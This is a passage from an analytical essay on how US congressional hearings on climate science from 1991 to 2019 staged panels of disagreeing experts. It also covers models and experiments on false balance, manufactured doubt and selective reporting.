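On 8 October 1991, Representative Rick Boucher, a Virginia Democrat, chaired a House subcommittee hearing on priorities for federal climate research. He heard from three scientists: Richard Lindzen of MIT; Jerry Mahlman, who ran a modelling laboratory for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA); and Ralph Cicerone, then a professor at the University of California, Irvine.

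The three disagreed about how serious warming would be, but Meyer, who studied the transcript, found that they all recommended more research, for different reasons. Mahlman listed predictions for the next 50 years, with a probability for each, and said more research would make them more specific. Lindzen expected more research to ease the concern about warming. Cicerone was neutral about the size of the danger, but thought it risky to understand so little about something so complex, and compared climate research to the study of cancer.

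In the discussion afterwards, all three agreed that policymakers could not use current models to decide what to do, and that useful answers would be available within about ten years. The members present generally accepted this. Don Ritter, a Pennsylvania Republican, did not want to "put the policy cart before the science horse". George Brown, the California Democrat who chaired the full committee, complained in a written statement that scientific uncertainty had become "an operational synonym for inaction", but he was not in the room to argue the point.

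Mahlman came closest to challenging the members in person. He told them that every decision he read about in the newspaper seemed to involve at least as much uncertainty as this one, and that he saw no "special status to this problem".

The ten-year forecast was fairly accurate about the science. In 2001 the IPCC concluded that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the recent warming. According to Meyer, everyone at the hearing had also assumed that better science would make the right policy clear. But Congress was no closer to agreeing on a policy in 2001 than it had been in 1991.

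### 1995: "balanced panels"

After Republicans took control of the House in 1995, Dana Rohrabacher of California became chair of the science committee's energy and environment subcommittee. That year he held three hearings titled "Scientific Integrity and Public Trust", on ozone depletion, global warming and dioxin (a toxic industrial by-product). Critics of environmental regulation had alleged that scientists were exaggerating all three dangers and suppressing dissent.

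The ozone hearing came first, on 20 September. The United States was about to stop producing CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, and two Republicans, Tom DeLay and John Doolittle, had introduced bills to slow or cancel the phase-out. Rohrabacher wanted to "hear from both sides equally", according to *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995), a report by FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. Fred Singer testified that "there is no scientific consensus on ozone depletion". Robert Watson, a White House science official who co-chaired the international ozone assessment, replied that hundreds of scientists, including some former sceptics, had worked on the assessments.

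Kevin Fay, who spoke for an alliance of 250 producers and users of CFCs, then supported Watson. He said its members had believed in 1980 that rigorous analysis would disprove the ozone theory, but that taking part in an international assessment in 1986 had persuaded them the risk was serious.

In the best-known exchange, Representative Lynn Rivers, a Michigan Democrat, challenged Representative Doolittle for seeming not to know the scientific assessments or the peer-reviewed research, which other specialists had checked before publication. Doolittle answered, "I'm not going to get involved in peer-review mumbo-jumbo." A former committee staff member who attended the hearing recounts this on the website of the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers.

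Peer review is an imperfect test, but a member who rejects it needs another way to compare Singer with Watson. Witnesses' own accounts of their credentials are a poor substitute. Singer told the subcommittee that he had published several peer-reviewed papers on his ozone theories. Environmental Research Foundation's *Political Science*, a campaigning newsletter, cites a report by Democratic staff who checked his claim and found one letter to the journal *Science* and two articles in magazines without peer review over the previous 20 years. A member could hardly have checked this during a five-minute turn.

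DeLay formed his opinion without the hearing. Asked that year where he got his assessment of ozone depletion, he said it came "from reading people like Fred Singer", in a passage quoted by the study-guide website LitCharts. The phase-out continued despite the hearing and the bills.

The climate hearing followed on 16 November, while Congress was considering large cuts to climate research. Rohrabacher said his subcommittee had "a duty to continue to present balanced panels". AIP reported that he had also invited Vice President Gore to answer the charge that the administration was stifling dissent, but that Gore declined. Seven witnesses testified on two panels. One, David Gardiner, came from the EPA. The other six took these positions.

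| Witness | Institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Guerrero | General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor | Models are limited, but continued emissions would still lead to warming |
| Jerry Mahlman | NOAA | The problem is "very real"; how to respond is a value judgement |
| Patrick Michaels | University of Virginia | Forecasts of warming have shrunk; reports of grave harm cannot be trusted |
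| Robert Watson | White House science office | Warming would strain ecosystems and economies; action can be cost-effective |
| William Nierenberg | Scripps Institution of Oceanography | Carbon dioxide is bound to affect the climate, but it is safe to wait before acting |
| Thomas Gale Moore | Hoover Institution | Warming would generally benefit people |

None of them denied that the climate would change, but a witness whose estimate of warming was close to the mainstream could still differ sharply from it on the effects or the remedy.

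Members sometimes exposed the weak points in an argument. Moore, an economist, had based his case on past warm periods in which populations grew. Rivers asked why, if warmer was better, most countries near the equator were poor. Moore answered that technology had made climate less important to human development. She then asked whether he could be certain that warming from carbon dioxide would have the same results as earlier warming. He could not, but said the air had held more carbon dioxide in the distant past. When Rivers objected that nobody was alive then, Moore agreed but said the Earth had not burned up.

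Vern Ehlers, a Michigan Republican, got a more useful response when he remarked that prevention is usually far cheaper than repair. Nierenberg, who had just said it was safe to wait, agreed that society should limit emissions in the short term "even if it costs a little bit". All seven witnesses also wanted research to continue, and Mahlman warned that the latest federal budget had reduced scientists' ability to collect data. A chair looking for common ground could have started with these points.

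Rohrabacher instead closed by saying he was "more skeptical now than before the hearing", although every scientist he had invited expected some human influence on the climate. His statement is weak evidence that the testimony changed his mind. FYI had quoted him two months earlier calling the theory of global warming "at worst...liberal clap trap", and a chair has political reasons to say that a hearing confirmed his doubts.

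Michaels also gave members two incompatible accounts of the dispute in his testimony. He called it a classic example of the normal tension between theory and data, but said that the scientific establishment had suppressed a minority. Meyer asks which it was. If the tension was normal, the earlier, higher forecasts were an early stage of research, and the subcommittee had no misconduct to investigate.

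### George Brown's report and a witness's reply

Brown, by then the committee's senior Democrat, published his staff's study of the three hearings on 23 October 1996, two weeks before a national election. The staff concluded that the hearings had produced no credible evidence of misconduct by scientists or agencies. House Science Committee Democrats' *Brown Releases Report on Fringe Science* (1996) summarises the study.

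Brown also accused the majority of assuming that neither government-funded research nor peer review could be trusted, that the truth was more likely to lie at the fringes of science than in the mainstream, and that Congress should settle scientific questions by acting as a "scientific court".

The report also criticised the majority's "sound science" standard, which required observations to prove a danger before the government could regulate it. Brown objected that this would exclude computer models and make it virtually impossible to prevent environmental harm. Such a rule would harm climate policy most, because nobody can yet observe the next fifty years of warming.

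The report was partisan, but parts of the record support it. Doolittle's remark about peer review fits the first charge well. The second and third are harder to prove, because a chair may invite dissenters without believing them, and Congress is entitled to ask how agencies spend research money. Brown wanted members to argue openly about their differences in values, as Mahlman had suggested in November when he called the response to warming a value judgement.

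One of the witnesses Brown had named as a "fringe scientist" replied in an article published by the Cato Institute. He said his testimony on dioxin had quoted or paraphrased the EPA's own Science Advisory Board. Almost all members of the board's review committee, on which he had served, had found the agency's account of the risks "not balanced", with "a tendency to overstate the possibility for danger". Before that, he had directed oversight of research on the herbicide Agent Orange for the Office of Technology Assessment. He wrote that the label would do him little harm, but that younger scientists who relied on federal money would take it as a warning of what would happen if they disagreed with the EPA.

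He has a good case about his own testimony. A witness who reports the findings of an official review board is not on the fringe, and Brown's staff should have distinguished him from witnesses whose claims the main assessments contradicted. But his reply is about dioxin and does not defend Singer's statements about ozone or Michaels's about climate.

Brown later settled on peer review as the test of whether advice deserved special weight. In a 1997 article that Meyer quotes, he wrote that without it an expert's advice was "nothing more than personal opinion". This test would have ruled out some of the claims made in 1995, but not Lindzen or Christy as witnesses, since both published in peer-reviewed journals.

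### 2005: a novelist testifies

The disagreement over peer review resurfaced in the Senate ten years later. On 28 September 2005, James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Committee on Environment and Public Works, opened a hearing on how science should inform environmental policy. His star witness was Michael Crichton, the author of *Jurassic Park*. Crichton's latest thriller, *State of Fear*, was about terrorists who create environmental disasters to draw attention to their cause, and its many footnotes cast doubt on global warming.

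*The Role of Science in Environmental Policy Making* (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, 2008), the printed record of the hearing, lists four witnesses besides Crichton. William Gray, a hurricane forecaster, doubted that humans were warming the planet. Donald Roberts spoke about malaria and the pesticide DDT. Richard Benedick had helped write the Montreal Protocol, and David Sandalow directed an environmental project at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. That left Benedick and Sandalow, neither of them a climate scientist, to defend mainstream climate research. James Hansen took part only through a document Senator Hillary Clinton submitted about how Crichton had distorted his predictions.

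Senators had stated their conclusions about Crichton before he spoke. Inhofe called the novel's footnotes "incontrovertibly scientific" and said he had tried to make the book required reading for the committee. James Jeffords, the senior minority member, asked why they were listening to a fiction writer a few weeks after Hurricane Katrina. Clinton objected that Crichton's views had not appeared in any scientific journal. Christopher Bond, a Missouri Republican, said his staff had compared the novel's footnotes with an environmental group's rebuttal and found that the group was attacking claims Crichton had not made.

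Those who wanted more science sometimes got it wrong too. Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, asked for "science facts" and then confused the hole in the ozone layer with global warming. He also asked whether there was any agreement that the Earth was getting warmer, though his written statement said everyone agreed that it was.

Inhofe had given each witness ten minutes, twice the usual time, but Jeffords, Clinton and Bond all said they would have to leave early. Several of the members with the firmest views would therefore miss some of the testimony.

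Meyer writes that Crichton and Gray testified that good science must be verifiable and repeatable, so climate models might never be useful for policy. Benedick and Sandalow, supported by Clinton and Senator Barbara Boxer, argued that peer review was the right standard. Meyer thinks Crichton's doubts about models were respectable. Naomi Oreskes, later a leading critic of the fossil fuel industry, and two colleagues had raised similar doubts in *Science* in 1994. Crichton preferred double-blind studies like those used in medicine, but these are much less helpful because there is no second Earth to use as a control.

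### 2011: Richard Muller's temperature data

Republicans won back the House in the 2010 elections, and on 31 March 2011 the science committee held a hearing on the "processes used to create" climate science and policy. The chair, Ralph Hall of Texas, began with the emails leaked from a British climate research centre in 2009, which he saw as evidence that leading scientists had not followed accepted practices.

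Besides Christy, Hall had five witnesses: a marketing professor, an economist, an energy lawyer, the physicist Richard Muller, and Kerry Emanuel, a hurricane specialist at MIT. Emanuel testified for the mainstream view, according to FYI's *House Science Hearing Showcases Partisan Climate Debate* (2011).

Muller, who taught at Berkeley, had long questioned the surface temperature records and was leading a project to build a new record. Republicans had good reason to expect his help, but he testified that his research had found the existing data adequate and that the data supported the conclusion that the climate was changing.

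Muller had checked the work of people he doubted and reported that it held up, the kind of result a hearing on scientific processes might have been designed to find. But according to FYI, the questions soon turned to the EPA's procedures, the cost of giving up coal, the leaked emails and whether the lawyer, Peter Glaser, was repeating a brief he had written for clients. Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas, the senior Democrat, asked the three scientists whether temperatures were rising and whether greenhouse gases were partly responsible. Muller answered yes to both and said the real issue was how much warming was still to come. Hall ended the hearing by saying he had invited the witnesses because they had raised questions about climate science, and he promised further hearings on those questions.

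J. Scott Armstrong, the marketing professor, would have given a very different impression to members who heard only the opening statements. He specialised in forecasting methods, and said that the IPCC had violated 72 of the 89 relevant principles in a handbook he had produced with other experts. He himself forecast no long-term warming, according to the transcript, the House Science Committee's *Climate Change* (2012). Armstrong was speaking about the future and Muller about past measurements, so their statements did not strictly contradict each other, but few members would have had time to work that out.

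Donna Edwards, a Maryland Democrat, asked whether any witness had ever received money from the energy industry. Muller and Glaser said they had, and Christy and Emanuel said they had not. Armstrong could not recall, and the economist, David Montgomery, said only his consulting firm had worked for such companies. The answers were a misleading guide to who the contrarians were, because Christy disputed the models and Muller had confirmed the warming.

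Johnson complained instead that Republicans had claimed for years that a large group of scientists who rejected human-caused warming had been silenced. Now that the party could invite anyone it liked, she asked, "where are they?" She considered only three of the six witnesses to be scientists with relevant expertise, and none of those three denied that humans were affecting the climate.

She compared the hearing unfavourably with one that Brian Baird, a Democrat, had chaired in November 2010. Baird's hearing ran for four hours and had three panels, each on a separate issue and each with a Republican witness. That format still gives dissenters a place, since Lindzen testified there, and it makes it harder to mistake an argument about the cost of a regulation for one about whether the planet is warming.

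### 2017: three critics and Michael Mann

The March 2017 panel of Judith Curry, Christy, Roger Pielke Jr. and Michael Mann met the day after President Trump ordered the EPA to reconsider its main rule on power plant emissions. Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who now chaired the committee, accepted that humans play a role in climate change but called alarming predictions "nothing more than wild guesses" (House Science Committee, *Climate Science*, 2017). Johnson pointed out that the three witnesses called by the majority had together appeared before Congress at least 20 times in the past decade.

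Climate Feedback's *House Science Hearing on Climate Science* quotes Curry as testifying that scientists do not know how much humans have contributed to recent warming. Mann said there was a worthwhile debate about solutions, but no longer one about whether the problem existed. Pielke saw little scientific basis for claims that emissions had made hurricanes, floods and droughts worse, and Mann accused him of using old data. Members could not check that accusation during the hearing because doing so would have required comparing datasets.

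Members were better equipped to argue about how witnesses treated each other. Rohrabacher, still on the committee 22 years after his "balanced panels", rebuked Mann for calling Curry a denier in his written testimony. He called this "a Stalinistic tactic", according to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine. Curry spoke of a "war from within science", in which she said researchers passed off their political opinions as expertise.

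As in 1991 and 1995, the witnesses did agree that the government should keep paying for research, in this case the satellites, ocean instruments and other systems that observe the climate. Pielke, one of the academics Representative Grijalva had written about in 2015, also called for a truce in congressional investigations of individual researchers. Mann, who had faced congressional scrutiny himself, supported the idea.

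Early in the hearing, Johnson submitted her staff's report on the majority's nearly two-year investigation of a temperature study by NOAA scientists. Smith accepted it for the record, mentioned another inquiry into the same matter, and said that if nothing else "it probably all proves that the science is not yet settled". His committee had started the investigation, so he was citing a dispute that members of Congress had helped create as evidence that scientists disagreed.

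### Why hearings do not settle expert disagreements

Meyer argues that a hearing would not resolve such conflicts even if every witness were sincere. He compared the hearings of October 1991, November 1995 and September 2005 and found much the same arguments in all three, although climate science had advanced considerably in between.

Scientists on a panel can disagree honestly, because specialists in different fields study different parts of a problem and have different standards of evidence. Each considers himself objective and thinks the other is not. Someone who believes that science gives a single objective answer will hear them disagree and conclude that one of them must be distorting the facts. A few witnesses also represent only a small part of what researchers know, and members cannot tell from the panel what is missing.

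Witnesses make this worse by mixing established findings with personal judgements and values. In 1995, for example, Nierenberg testified that carbon dioxide was bound to influence the climate, which nearly every specialist accepted. He added that it would leave the atmosphere sooner than people had thought, a technical judgement based on recent calculations. He then concluded that society could safely wait, a conclusion that also depends on how much risk people should accept. A member could easily have taken all three statements as the findings of an eminent oceanographer.

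Meyer also argues that scientists can use uncertainty to ask for more research funding, and politicians can use it to put off a decision. The 1991 hearing fits this part of the argument best, because three scientists who disagreed about the danger all asked for research, and the members were happy to wait for it.

Meyer thinks hearings are still useful for adding to the public record or building support for a policy that members already favour. When members need to understand a disputed subject, he would rather have a neutral body with some expertise gather the evidence, as the Office of Technology Assessment did before Congress closed it. In 1994 the office published a report that calmly set out the weaknesses of climate models alongside the reasons for concern. Meyer also wants members to admit that they regularly make decisions without certainty, a point Mahlman made to them in 1991.

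His evidence is thin. He says he chose the three hearings "somewhat haphazardly", so they may not be typical, and one was built around a novelist, which was probably unusual. He did not try to trace any hearing's effect on policy because he thought it would be extremely difficult.

Meyer is also too even-handed about the substance. Some of the disputed questions had right and wrong answers, and later evidence went against Lindzen's prediction that warming would be minor and Michaels's forecast for the coming century. But it took years of measurements to show this, and researchers did that work outside the hearing room. The same kind of work revealed the errors in Christy's satellite record and produced Muller's answer about the surface thermometers. The 2011 and 2017 hearings took place after Meyer wrote, and they fit his argument better than some of his own examples do.

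### 2019: a panel with little to dispute

On 13 February 2019, less than two years after Mann's appearance, the same House committee, now chaired by Johnson, held a hearing on the state of climate science. The witnesses barely disagreed about the science. Robert Kopp of Rutgers University testified that humans were responsible for essentially all the warming since 1950, and that net carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall to zero to stabilise the climate. The reporter Brock Hall (2019) wrote in *Democrat-led House Science Committee holds first hearing on climate change* that Kopp's testimony matched that of the other witnesses.

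The Republicans' witness was Joseph Majkut, a climate scientist by training who directed climate policy at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank (Niskanen Center, *Joseph Majkut testifies about the state of climate science*). Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's new senior Republican, said that the climate was changing and that "global industrial activity has played a role". Lucas also praised Majkut's support for carbon capture, advanced nuclear power and renewable energy research (House Science Committee, *The State of Climate Science and Why It Matters*, 2019, transcript).

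Since 2017, Democrats had won the House and Smith had retired. Banerjee (2019), who covered the hearing for Inside Climate News, called the new focus on mainstream research "a marked break" from Smith's six years as chair. The science had not changed enough to explain the difference. Two major assessments had come out in 2018, but the IPCC had already called human influence the dominant cause of warming in 2013.

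The new majority is only part of the explanation. The Republicans could have given their witness seat to Christy or Curry, just as the Democrats had given theirs to Mann two years before, but they chose someone who accepted the mainstream assessment and wanted to discuss technology. Inside Climate News' *With Democrats in Charge, House Science Committee Talks About Climate Science* reported a "subtle shift" among younger Republican members, who acknowledged the evidence that humans were warming the planet.

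Lucas still disagreed with many Democrats. He opposed policies that would require 100 percent renewable energy because he expected them to raise prices and sacrifice reliable power from nuclear and fossil fuels. Members could argue with him about that without first deciding which climate scientist to believe.

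## How a balanced panel can mislead: models and experiments

When one scientist affirms a claim and another denies it, a member of Congress has to decide whether their disagreement is evidence about the claim. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, the answer depends on how the committee found its witnesses.

Suppose a legislator gives a claim a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, 95 percent of experts affirm it, and if it is false, 50 percent do. At the hearing, one witness affirms the claim and one denies it.

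If the committee had drawn the two names at random from a list of experts, the chance of getting one who affirms the claim and one who denies it would be 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095, if the claim were true, and 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5, if it were false. The legislator should then lower the probability that the claim is true to 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.5), or about 16 percent. The drop is steep because a denial is ten times as likely when the claim is false, while an affirmation is only about twice as likely when it is true.

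Committees do not draw witnesses at random. If each party picks one witness and can always find someone who shares its view, the panel will have one witness on each side whether the claim is true or false. The legislator therefore learns nothing from the split and should stay at 50 percent.

| Panel | How the committee chose it | Chance of this panel if the claim is true | If it is false | Probability afterwards |
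|---|---|---|---|---|
| One affirms, one denies | At random | 0.095 | 0.5 | 16% |
| One affirms, one denies | One pick by each party | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Nine affirm, one denies | At random | 0.315 | 0.010 | 97% |

A legislator who thought it equally likely that the witnesses were chosen at random or by the parties would end up at 42 percent, so even someone who half suspects that the parties chose the panel will give the split too much weight.

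A paired panel therefore does not show how expert opinion is divided, however good or bad its arguments are. A panel's make-up is informative only when a party cannot find the witness it wants. Eddie Bernice Johnson reasoned this way in 2011, when she asked where all the silenced sceptics were, since Republicans could now invite anyone they liked.

### Why reporters quote both sides

Broadcasters and newspapers have paired opposing experts too. From 1949 to 1987, the Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to air opposing views on controversial public issues. Newspapers did much the same without a rule. Until 1979, the New York Times routinely quoted the Tobacco Institute on the link between smoking and cancer, according to Shapiro's *Special Interests and the Media* (2016).

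The best-known measurement of balance in climate change coverage is a 2004 study by Boykoff and Boykoff. According to Shapiro's summary of that study and a companion study of television, most national newspaper articles and nightly news segments on climate change still gave "roughly equal attention" to both sides in the early 2000s. On television, 69 percent of broadcasts on human-caused warming from 1995 to 2004 did so.

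Later counts used different measures, so they cannot show exactly how fast the practice declined. Between 2000 and 2010, the ten largest American newspapers cited the two most prominent sceptical scientists 31 percent as often as the most-cited scientist on the other side. In 2009 and 2010, 34 percent of climate articles in The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal included a sceptical voice, though a single sentence was enough to count. Neither count covers the years since 2010.

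Shapiro, an economist, built a model to explain why a reporter who knows the truth might still present both sides as equal. In the model, a voter has to choose a policy without knowing which of two states of the world is real, and initially considers them equally likely. The scientific evidence either clearly supports one state or is ambiguous. Two interest groups want opposite policies. When the evidence goes against one of them, that group can pay to produce a counter-claim, for example by finding a credentialed expert, and the voter cannot tell the claim from a fact.

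The voter also worries that the reporter may be "captured", meaning committed to one side whatever the evidence. Captured reporters always give one-sided reports, so an uncaptured reporter who accurately gives one side risks looking captured. Quoting both sides avoids this risk. Reporters need a good reputation because voters pay for their future work, so they quote both sides whenever a counter-claim is available. The voter then learns nothing from the report and chooses a policy halfway between the two extremes.

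Whether an interest group produces a claim depends on how much the claim costs. In the limiting case where nearly all reporters are uncaptured and care about their reputation, a claim moves policy from the group's worst outcome to the midpoint, which is worth half of what the group has at stake. An industry with $1 billion at stake would therefore pay up to $500 million for a claim. The American Petroleum Institute's 1998 proposal for a data centre was priced at $5 million, or 1% of that amount.

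Better science does not solve the problem in this model. When the evidence is clear more often, the losing group has more reason to obscure it, so the voter loses more compared with honest reporting.

Shapiro also considers a rule that forces reporters to include every available claim. The rule hurts the voter if claims cost less than half of what is at stake, since even honest reporters must then repeat them. It helps if claims cost more, because it stops captured reporters from hiding inconvenient facts. Similarly, giving the minority party a witness can let in a weak claim, but it also limits what a chair can leave out. In March 2017, members would have heard only the majority's three critics if Democrats had not been able to invite Michael Mann.

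In one respect, hearings should work better than the basic model predicts. Members usually know which party invited a witness, and Shapiro finds that voters learn more when they know a reporter's political leaning, because a report that goes against it is hard to dismiss. When Richard Muller told the Republicans who had invited him that the temperature records were sound, members had more reason to believe him than if Democrats had invited him.

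Shapiro acknowledges that the model understates how much voters learn. Under a wide range of assumptions, the voter never learns anything, yet Americans did eventually accept that smoking causes cancer. The model describes a force that slows learning but doesn't explain how beliefs change over the years.

### How much doubt an industry will pay for

Shapiro treats scientific evidence as either clear or useless, but evidence on climate accumulated gradually. In *Manufacturing doubt*, Bramoullé and Orset (2018) ask how an industry's spending should change as scientists become more certain.

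In their model, scientists run experiments and update the probability that a pollutant is harmful. The industry can pay for reports that the pollutant is harmless. Citizens don't know about the industry's role and treat each report as an independent experiment. The government then regulates according to what citizens believe, even if scientists disagree.

The working-paper version, *Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015), gives a formula for citizens' belief, which can be written as:

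citizens' belief = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × R^m)

Here p is the probability scientists give to harm, m is the number of industry reports, and R is how many times more likely an experiment is to be right than wrong. Suppose experiments are right two times out of three, so R is 2, and scientists are 90 percent sure of harm. One industry report lowers citizens' confidence in harm to 82 percent, a second to 69, a third to 53 and a fourth to 36.

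The first report lowers citizens' belief by 8 points and the fourth by 17. A small campaign therefore achieves little when scientists are fairly sure of harm, and the industry does best to spend either a lot or nothing. If scientists were 99 percent sure, it would take seven reports to bring citizens' belief below 50 percent, compared with four when they are 90 percent sure.

The industry's best strategy has three stages. While scientists think harm is unlikely, reassuring the public isn't worth the cost. As they grow more worried, the industry spends more and more to hold public belief at a fixed target. Past a critical level of scientific certainty, this costs too much, and the industry abruptly stops spending. A campaign may therefore be at its largest just before it ends, when scientists are already fairly sure of harm.

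Bramoullé and Orset think their model can explain long delays between scientific agreement and regulation, and sudden reversals in what industries say. The model fits the climate record only in part. Contrarian claims in members' speeches peaked during the big policy fights, so the threat of new policy seems to matter as well as the state of the science. The model also leaves out scientists who sincerely dispute the evidence, and who have no reason to stop testifying when industry spending stops paying off.

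The model's main assumption, that citizens do not take into account who paid for a report, is a strong one. Citizens who knew the funder could discount the report, and the industry's spending would have less effect. How well Congress can discount testimony in the same way depends on what witnesses disclose, and House rules have never required them to list research grants from companies.

### Misleading people with genuine results

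An industry can mislead policymakers without producing any research of its own. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) shows this with computer simulations in which nobody fakes a result or runs a bad experiment.

In the model, a group of scientists chooses between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. The old one works 50 percent of the time. The new one is slightly better, but the scientists do not know this. In each round, those who favour the new treatment test it a fixed number of times and share their results with colleagues. Everyone then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The simulation ends when the scientists agree. In most runs, they all end up at least 99 percent sure that the new treatment is better.

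Policymakers start out sceptical of the new treatment, run no experiments and listen to some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who looks through all the scientists' results and passes on only those in which the new treatment happened to do badly.

In many simulations, the scientists converged on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. This happened, for example, when 20 scientists each tested a treatment ten times per round and the treatment worked 55 percent of the time. Without the propagandist, policymakers lagged only slightly behind the scientists.

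The propagandist succeeds because small studies often give misleading results by chance. When a treatment works 55 percent of the time, about 26 percent of ten-trial studies will record more failures than successes. If all 20 scientists are testing it, the propagandist gets about five misleading results per round. With 100 trials per study, the share falls to about 13 percent, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1 percent.

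In climate science, a short temperature record is the equivalent of a small study. Patrick Michaels's nine-year test of James Hansen's forecast used such a record, and its result depended heavily on the starting year. Someone free to choose the dates could usually find a run of years with little warming without misreporting any measurements.

On average, a policymaker's belief after each round follows a simple rule:

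new belief = old belief × effect of the scientists × effect of the propagandist

The scientists' effect is greater than 1 and the propagandist's is less than 1, so belief rises if their product is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. When it is below 1, a long scientific debate lowers belief further, because the propagandist has more rounds in which to find misleading results. Adding scientists can also help the propagandist if policymakers still listen to the same few, because the propagandist then has more studies to choose from. Policymakers do better when they hear directly from a larger share of the scientists.

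Weatherall and colleagues also model a propagandist who pays for experiments and publishes only the convenient ones. The propagandist does best by making each study as small as possible. A propagandist who can afford 1,000 trials could call each one a study and publish the 450 or so that failed. But selecting from other people's work is often more effective, and it is cheaper and harder to detect.

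The simulation closest to a hearing replaces the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist, who is the policymakers' only source. In each round the journalist reports one result in favour of the new treatment and one against. If nobody has produced a result for one side that round, the journalist repeats an old one. Policymakers still move towards the truth, because the favourable results are slightly stronger on average, but much more slowly than if the journalist reported everything. Reporting one result from each side never left them better informed than reporting two results picked at random, and often left them worse informed.

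These policymakers take each result at face value without accounting for how it reached them, which is the same mistake a legislator makes by treating a paired panel as a random draw. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that people could learn to adjust for this, but they did not model it. They also accept that simulations can prove only that the strategy can work, not what happened in the tobacco case.

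### Experiments with one comment from each side

*Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tests whether real people make this mistake. It is the strictest experiment on the question because every participant saw exactly how the experts had divided.

Koehler analysed answers from 393 of the 402 Americans he recruited online. Each participant saw one statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. About half saw only these percentages. The others also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, and knew that the comments came from opposite sides.

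| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

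Participants rated how far the economists agreed. The paired comments clearly lowered the ratings for the two statements on which economists strongly agreed, but made little difference for the two on which they were divided. People who had read the comments were also less likely to think there was enough agreement on the strong-consensus statements to guide government policy.

The comments blurred the difference between agreed and divided statements, but the effects were small. This blurring accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in perceived agreement and 2 percent of the variation in the policy answers, after allowing for other factors. The order of the comments also affected the policy answers, which averaged 3.25 on a five-point scale when the supportive economist came first and 2.87 when the opponent did.

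Koehler used film reviews in three earlier experiments with almost 800 people. Participants estimated each film's overall score from a count of positive, mixed and negative reviews, and some also read the most positive and most negative excerpts. Those who read the excerpts were worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The two smaller effects only just reached statistical significance. The largest came from the experiment that made participants pay attention to each excerpt by having them rate it.

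A hearing also directs attention to individuals, usually without showing a tally of expert opinion, so its effect could well be larger. But Koehler used films and economics partly because few participants would have strong opinions about them, and more people have strong opinions about climate.

The earlier experiments that Koehler reviews had mixed results. In several, newspaper articles that balanced the claim that vaccines cause autism against the mainstream view made readers think experts were less certain. A 2004 experiment found no reliable effect from adding a comment by a dissenting expert. In a 2012 experiment, disagreement between articles made one topic seem more uncertain and another less uncertain.

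Imundo (2021) reports three experiments on climate in which reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when a mainstream view accompanied it. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. If members of Congress respond the same way, a contrarian novelist could lower their estimates of scientific agreement as much as a contrarian professor of meteorology.

### Telling people where most experts stand

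One remedy is to keep both witnesses and add a weight-of-evidence statement, which tells the audience how many experts hold each view. Such statements helped counteract the contrarian view in Imundo's experiments, and they reduced the effect of false balance in other experiments that Koehler cites. One statement worked better with a photograph of scientists representing the majority. In Koehler's own results, even exact percentages did not remove the effect completely.

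Correcting people's estimates of expert agreement may not change what they want the government to do. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, a reanalysis of a well-known experiment on telling people about the scientific consensus, lists several disappointing results from other teams. Bolsen and Druckman found in 2017 that such messages did not increase support for climate policies and backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans. That year, Dixon, Hmielowski and Ma tried to replicate part of the original experiment and found the messages "ineffective at influencing beliefs about climate change".

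A committee could also represent the weight of evidence by inviting more mainstream witnesses. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested this idea in three laboratory experiments with 887 participants, nearly all German university students. Participants read about an invented disease and a vaccine against it, then watched a mock television discussion. Some saw three advocates of the vaccine and three opponents, and others saw five advocates and one opponent. Before and after watching, they reported their attitude to the vaccine and their intention to get it.

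The discussion made students less favourable to the vaccine, and outnumbering the opponents did not reliably help. In the first experiment, with 101 students, there was weak evidence that it helped when an advocate answered the opponent's claims, but this effect did not appear in the second, with 390. In both experiments, only one person on each side spoke. In the third, with 396 students, everyone spoke, and outnumbering the opponents still made no detectable difference.

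This is consistent with the finding by Weatherall and colleagues that hearing from more scientists helps. The extra scientists in their model bring new data, while Schmid and colleagues divided the same arguments among more speakers. Schmid and colleagues also measured what viewers thought of the vaccine, not how they thought experts were split, so a panel of five against one might still correct a viewer's impression of expert opinion. But a committee that adds four mainstream scientists who repeat the first one's points would probably not change many minds.

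A written warning before the discussion worked better. It explained false balance in general terms, without saying whether the coming discussion was an example. In the second and third experiments, it reduced the damage to students' intention to get vaccinated and to their confidence in the vaccine. It also benefited their general attitude in the second experiment, but this effect was not significant in the third. A committee chair could easily read out a similar warning, though it might be less convincing from a partisan chair than from a researcher.

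### Whether a scientist should turn up

Some scientists worry that appearing beside a contrarian gives the contrarian credibility. In six online experiments with 1,773 participants in total, Schmid and colleagues tested whether an advocate for science should answer a science denier or stay away. Participants heard or read a denier's arguments, which were about vaccination in five experiments and climate change in one. Some then got a reply that gave the facts, pointed out a misleading technique (such as demanding that a vaccine be 100 percent safe), or did both. The rest got no reply.

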